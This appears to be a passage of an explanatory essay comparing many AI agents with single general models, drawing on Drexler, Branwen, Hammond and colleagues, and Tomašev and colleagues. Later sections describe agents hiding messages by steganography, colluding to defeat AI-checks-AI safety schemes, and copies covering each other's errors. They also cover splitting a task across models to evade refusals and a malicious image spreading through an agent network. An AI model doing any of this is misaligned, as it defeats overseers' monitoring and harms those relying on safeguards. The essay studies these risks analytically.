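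For this reason, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that alignment is not enough. They define alignment as making an AI system act on the values of whoever it works for. They also discuss letting one agent act for several parties. That removes the contest between agents, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each party gets, and the towns would have to agree to share an agent. Epoch AI forecast trained teams mostly for agents with the same provider or user, and called the future of agents from different labs with competing interests far more uncertain.

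### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler expected many bounded services instead of one general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that people want particular jobs done, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. He wrote that a collection of services could do all these jobs, including developing new services. He thought this would leave little practical reason to build a single agent that kept rewriting itself.

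A service with a bounded task can still know a great deal. Drexler's example is a translator that has deep knowledge of philosophy, geophysics and engineering but only turns one text into another.

He also proposed matching each request with a service by representing both as lists of numbers and choosing the closest match. Suppose the first number stands for translation and the second for law, and a request to translate a contract is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.80 with a general translator at (1, 0), 0.60 with a legal adviser at (0, 1), and 0.96 with a legal translator at (0.6, 0.8), which the system would choose. If no service were close enough, the system could pass the request to a service that trains new ones.

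Drexler pointed out that neural networks already divide work internally in a similar way. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, each input activates only some of the network's parts. A single general model may therefore have learned, within one set of weights, a division of labour like the one he described.

Drexler was too sceptical about how much one model could learn. He saw no good reason to train a single undifferentiated system for tasks as different as witty conversation and skilful driving. General models now converse, translate, write software and prove theorems, though Waymo still puts small specialist networks in its cars. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025), he writes that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models could become.

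His account of how AI systems would learn has held up better. If *N* self-driving cars send their experience to one developer, it can collect a given amount in 1/*N* of the time one car would need. If the developer also corrects each new kind of error promptly, any particular car has at most about a 1/*N* chance of being the one that makes it. Language model developers likewise train centrally and release copies with fixed weights. This argument favours running many instances of a few sets of weights, at least among agents doing similar work. It also conflicts with Sutton's hope that each agent will keep learning on the job, unless those agents can share what they learn.

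By 2025 Drexler expected large general models to orchestrate small specialist models. His economic argument starts from the cost of training, which grows roughly with parameters times training tokens. Developers usually increase both together, so a model ten times larger costs about a hundred times as much. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Together, the 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters as the single large one.

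But each of those models would have to learn English and basic arithmetic, so they would use much of the extra capacity to store the same knowledge. Drexler acknowledges other drawbacks, such as the work of finding experts to choose training data and check results, and thinks AI will reduce them. So far, large general models direct other agents, as he predicted, but those agents are often copies of general models.

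### Why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen predicts that competition will push people to let AI act for itself. The essay replies to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to a person. People sometimes read Branwen's forecast as a prediction of one unified AI, which is a different claim.

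One reason is speed. Suppose a system takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it, so this safeguard takes 10% of the time. If the system becomes ten times faster, the process takes 1.9 minutes, and approval accounts for more than half of it. However fast the system gets, the process can't take less than a minute. People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen writes that by around 2007, victories in chess contests between teams of people and programs increasingly came from human mistakes, including misclicks.

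Branwen's other reason is that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, how long to think about each part of a problem and what to look up. It can also act as a tool by only answering questions. The best agent therefore can't be worse than the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

This forecast has held up well. OpenAI trained o3 to decide when to call tools, and coding agents now make changes themselves instead of suggesting them to a programmer. But the forecast is about how much an AI does without a person, so the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes fit it as well as a single agent would. Branwen's argument favours one model over many agents only in the limited sense that the trained model takes over decisions that people or separate programs used to make.

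Branwen and Drexler also disagree less than it first appears. Drexler counted agents with bounded tasks among the AI services he described, although Branwen summarises him as predicting that narrow tools will win economically. A general model that spends an afternoon fixing one fault and then stops fits both forecasts.

### General ability without a general agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. Together they can produce a report that none could produce alone.

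The example depends on giving each agent only some of the tools. Today, a single agent with a search engine, access to files and a code interpreter could attempt the whole report. A company might still prefer the team for its speed or accuracy, as Kim and colleagues found for financial analysis, but it wouldn't need four agents to attempt the report.

The hypothesis is more persuasive when the agents have different owners. A bank, a law firm and an insurer each have records and permissions that they will not hand to anyone else's agent, however capable. If their agents can hire one another, the network can do work that no single member could. Tomašev and colleagues also expect cost to keep the network varied, because most jobs don't need the most expensive model.

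How quickly such a network forms would depend on how easily agents can connect. Two standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, already help agents find tools and communicate. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting became almost effortless, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A better orchestrator could also suddenly make a collection of ordinary agents much more capable.

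A patchwork of agents might become general without anyone noticing because, unlike a single model, it is never released by a developer who could test it first. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that regularly complete tasks none of their members can do, across many subjects, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its design monitors individual agents and pairs but could not detect such a cluster.

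Progress in single models has weakened part of the case for using many agents. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that individual models had patchy skills and that most could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. General models have since become much stronger, so a network of agents has fewer gaps to fill, although the gaps that come from ownership haven't changed.

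### How much can people read?

When agents work through written messages, an overseer can read the messages and step in, but can do neither when a network plans internally. A single agent often writes out its reasoning too, so oversight depends on whether the reasoning is in text, which having several agents doesn't guarantee.

Agents' messages also omit most of their work, and there can still be too many to read. At ten seconds each, the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes run would take a person 7,500 hours to read, so an overseer would realistically have to rely on another AI. Agents might also hide information in innocent-looking text, which is called steganography. Hammond and colleagues list this as one way agents could collude.

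People may not always be able to read directly the messages that models exchange. Drexler expects models to stop using text and instead pass one another lists of numbers taken from inside their networks, which would save them from turning their reasoning into words and back. He thinks people could still monitor and limit which parts of the system communicate, though this would tell them less than reading the messages.

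### Ten firms with the same flaw

Suppose ten firms use AI agents to approve payments, and a new kind of attack has a 5% chance of working on any given model. If all ten use the same model, there is a 95% chance that no firm gets robbed and a 5% chance that all ten do. If they use ten models with unrelated weaknesses, the chance that at least one firm gets robbed is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

but the chance that all ten do is about one in ten trillion. On average, half a firm gets robbed in either case. Using different models makes small failures more common and total failure extremely unlikely, which is a good trade for a payment system on which a whole economy depends.

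Models from ten companies may still share weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues note that developers use overlapping training data and may train models on text that other models wrote.

Copies can also pass a problem to one another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single malicious image could spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents as they interacted normally. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if every compromised agent compromises one more in each round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million.

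Using copies of one model also has advantages. A developer who finds a flaw can fix every copy with one update, although a bad update will also reach all of them. Tomašev and colleagues think copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. But their similarity makes them poor supervisors of one another, and they may be more likely to help each other hide errors.

### Failures that no single agent causes

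Agents can each pass their safety tests and still cause harm together. Hammond and colleagues divide such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two coding agents that overwrite each other's changes have the same goal but fail to coordinate. The agents of the two river towns are in conflict. Pricing agents at rival shops collude if they learn to keep prices high, which their owners may like even though it hurts customers and can be illegal.

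Small errors can also build up as agents pass information along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and asked it factual questions after each rewrite. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% after eight rewrites. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the answers that were still correct, which someone testing a single rewrite could easily accept. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones would probably lose less.

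Splitting up a task can defeat safeguards as well. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still write one harmless-looking program, and a different model may write the next. Neither model's own safety test would catch this. Agents have also begun to coordinate in ways nobody planned, as in the website attack that Mollick mentioned in 2026.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends assembling the whole system in an isolated environment and running it for many rounds, since some failures take time to develop. This is much more work than testing each part, because ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more, and agents from other companies may join later. *EAIR* (2026) narrows the search to the points where one agent in a company hands work to another. For example, if a manager approves a payment of up to $5,000, the next agent may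 learn of the approval but not the limit. Engineers can then change what the handover must include and run the test again.

Models of similar ability can behave differently in groups. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Hammond and colleagues describe, copies of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini played a repeated game in which cooperation helped everyone, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how their successors would behave.

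### Who answers for the result

When one company runs 10,000 agents, an injured person knows whom to sue, but Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected what an agent did, neither may be liable. Courts have decided few cases about what people ought to expect from AI agents.

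Responsibility is also harder to assign when agents have different owners. Suppose a town's purchasing agent and a supplier's agent misunderstand each other and agree on the wrong pumps, the pumps fail in a flood, and residents lose $1 million. The town, the supplier and the developers of both models can each blame the others. Under joint and several liability, residents could recover the full amount from any party the court found responsible, and that party would have to pursue the others for their shares. This protects residents if the supplier has gone bankrupt, but it works only once a court has decided that someone is responsible for what each agent did.

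Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents identities that others can check, which would help a court establish whose agent did what. The number of owners matters more here than the number of instances. If a single agent served both the town and the supplier, a court would still have to decide which of them it was acting for when it chose the pumps.

### Is modular design safer?

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* attributes to Drexler the view that much of an AI system's safety could come from the design of the whole, so that it depends less on the alignment of each part. The underlying idea, as he writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is that "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." A developer can test components separately, have them check one another, limit each one's information and computing power, and stop each one from changing itself.

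The main objection is that the parts may not stay separate in practice. Hammond and colleagues point out that many safety schemes depend on one AI having different objectives from the AI it checks, and that collusion between the two would defeat these schemes. They found very few studies of how well such schemes resist collusion. They also warn, more speculatively, that harmful goals could emerge from large numbers of simple systems.

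Drexler accepts several of the dangers. He wrote in 2019 that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good enough services could be used to build dangerous agents. In 2025 he added that an orchestrator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources. Testing that orchestrator alone would reveal very little about the harm it could do.

Giving each agent separate permissions can enforce a division between them from outside the model. If ten copies of a model have different job titles but the same passwords, the titles don't enforce any division, so the copies are no safer than one agent.

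### Whether safer designs can compete

A division that reduces performance may not last, even if it works. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes how rigorous safety certification could make an agent slower and more expensive, which could lead customers to choose less careful rivals. Branwen's example of human approval shows that the disadvantage can grow as models get faster.

Drexler replies that the pressure to let AI decide varies between decisions. It is strong in a fast-moving market or a battle, where speed matters greatly. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and depend less on speed, so people have time to compare advice. In the earlier example, if only 1 decision in 100 needs a minute of human approval, the average delay falls from 60 seconds to 0.6, but it is hard to make sure the system recognises which decisions need approval.

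Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, in which people check what agents produce before it affects the outside world. Such a market would be safer, but an agent inside it would earn less than one that could act freely, so companies would have a reason to leave.

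Whether companies remove safeguards depends partly on who pays for accidents. Suppose a safeguard costs $0.20 per task and prevents a $1 million accident that would otherwise happen once in a million tasks. It prevents $1.00 of damage per task on average, so a company that must pay for the full damage will keep it. If the company would have to pay only $100,000, perhaps because nobody can prove which agent was at fault, the safeguard saves it only $0.10 per task on average, and it will do better to remove the safeguard.
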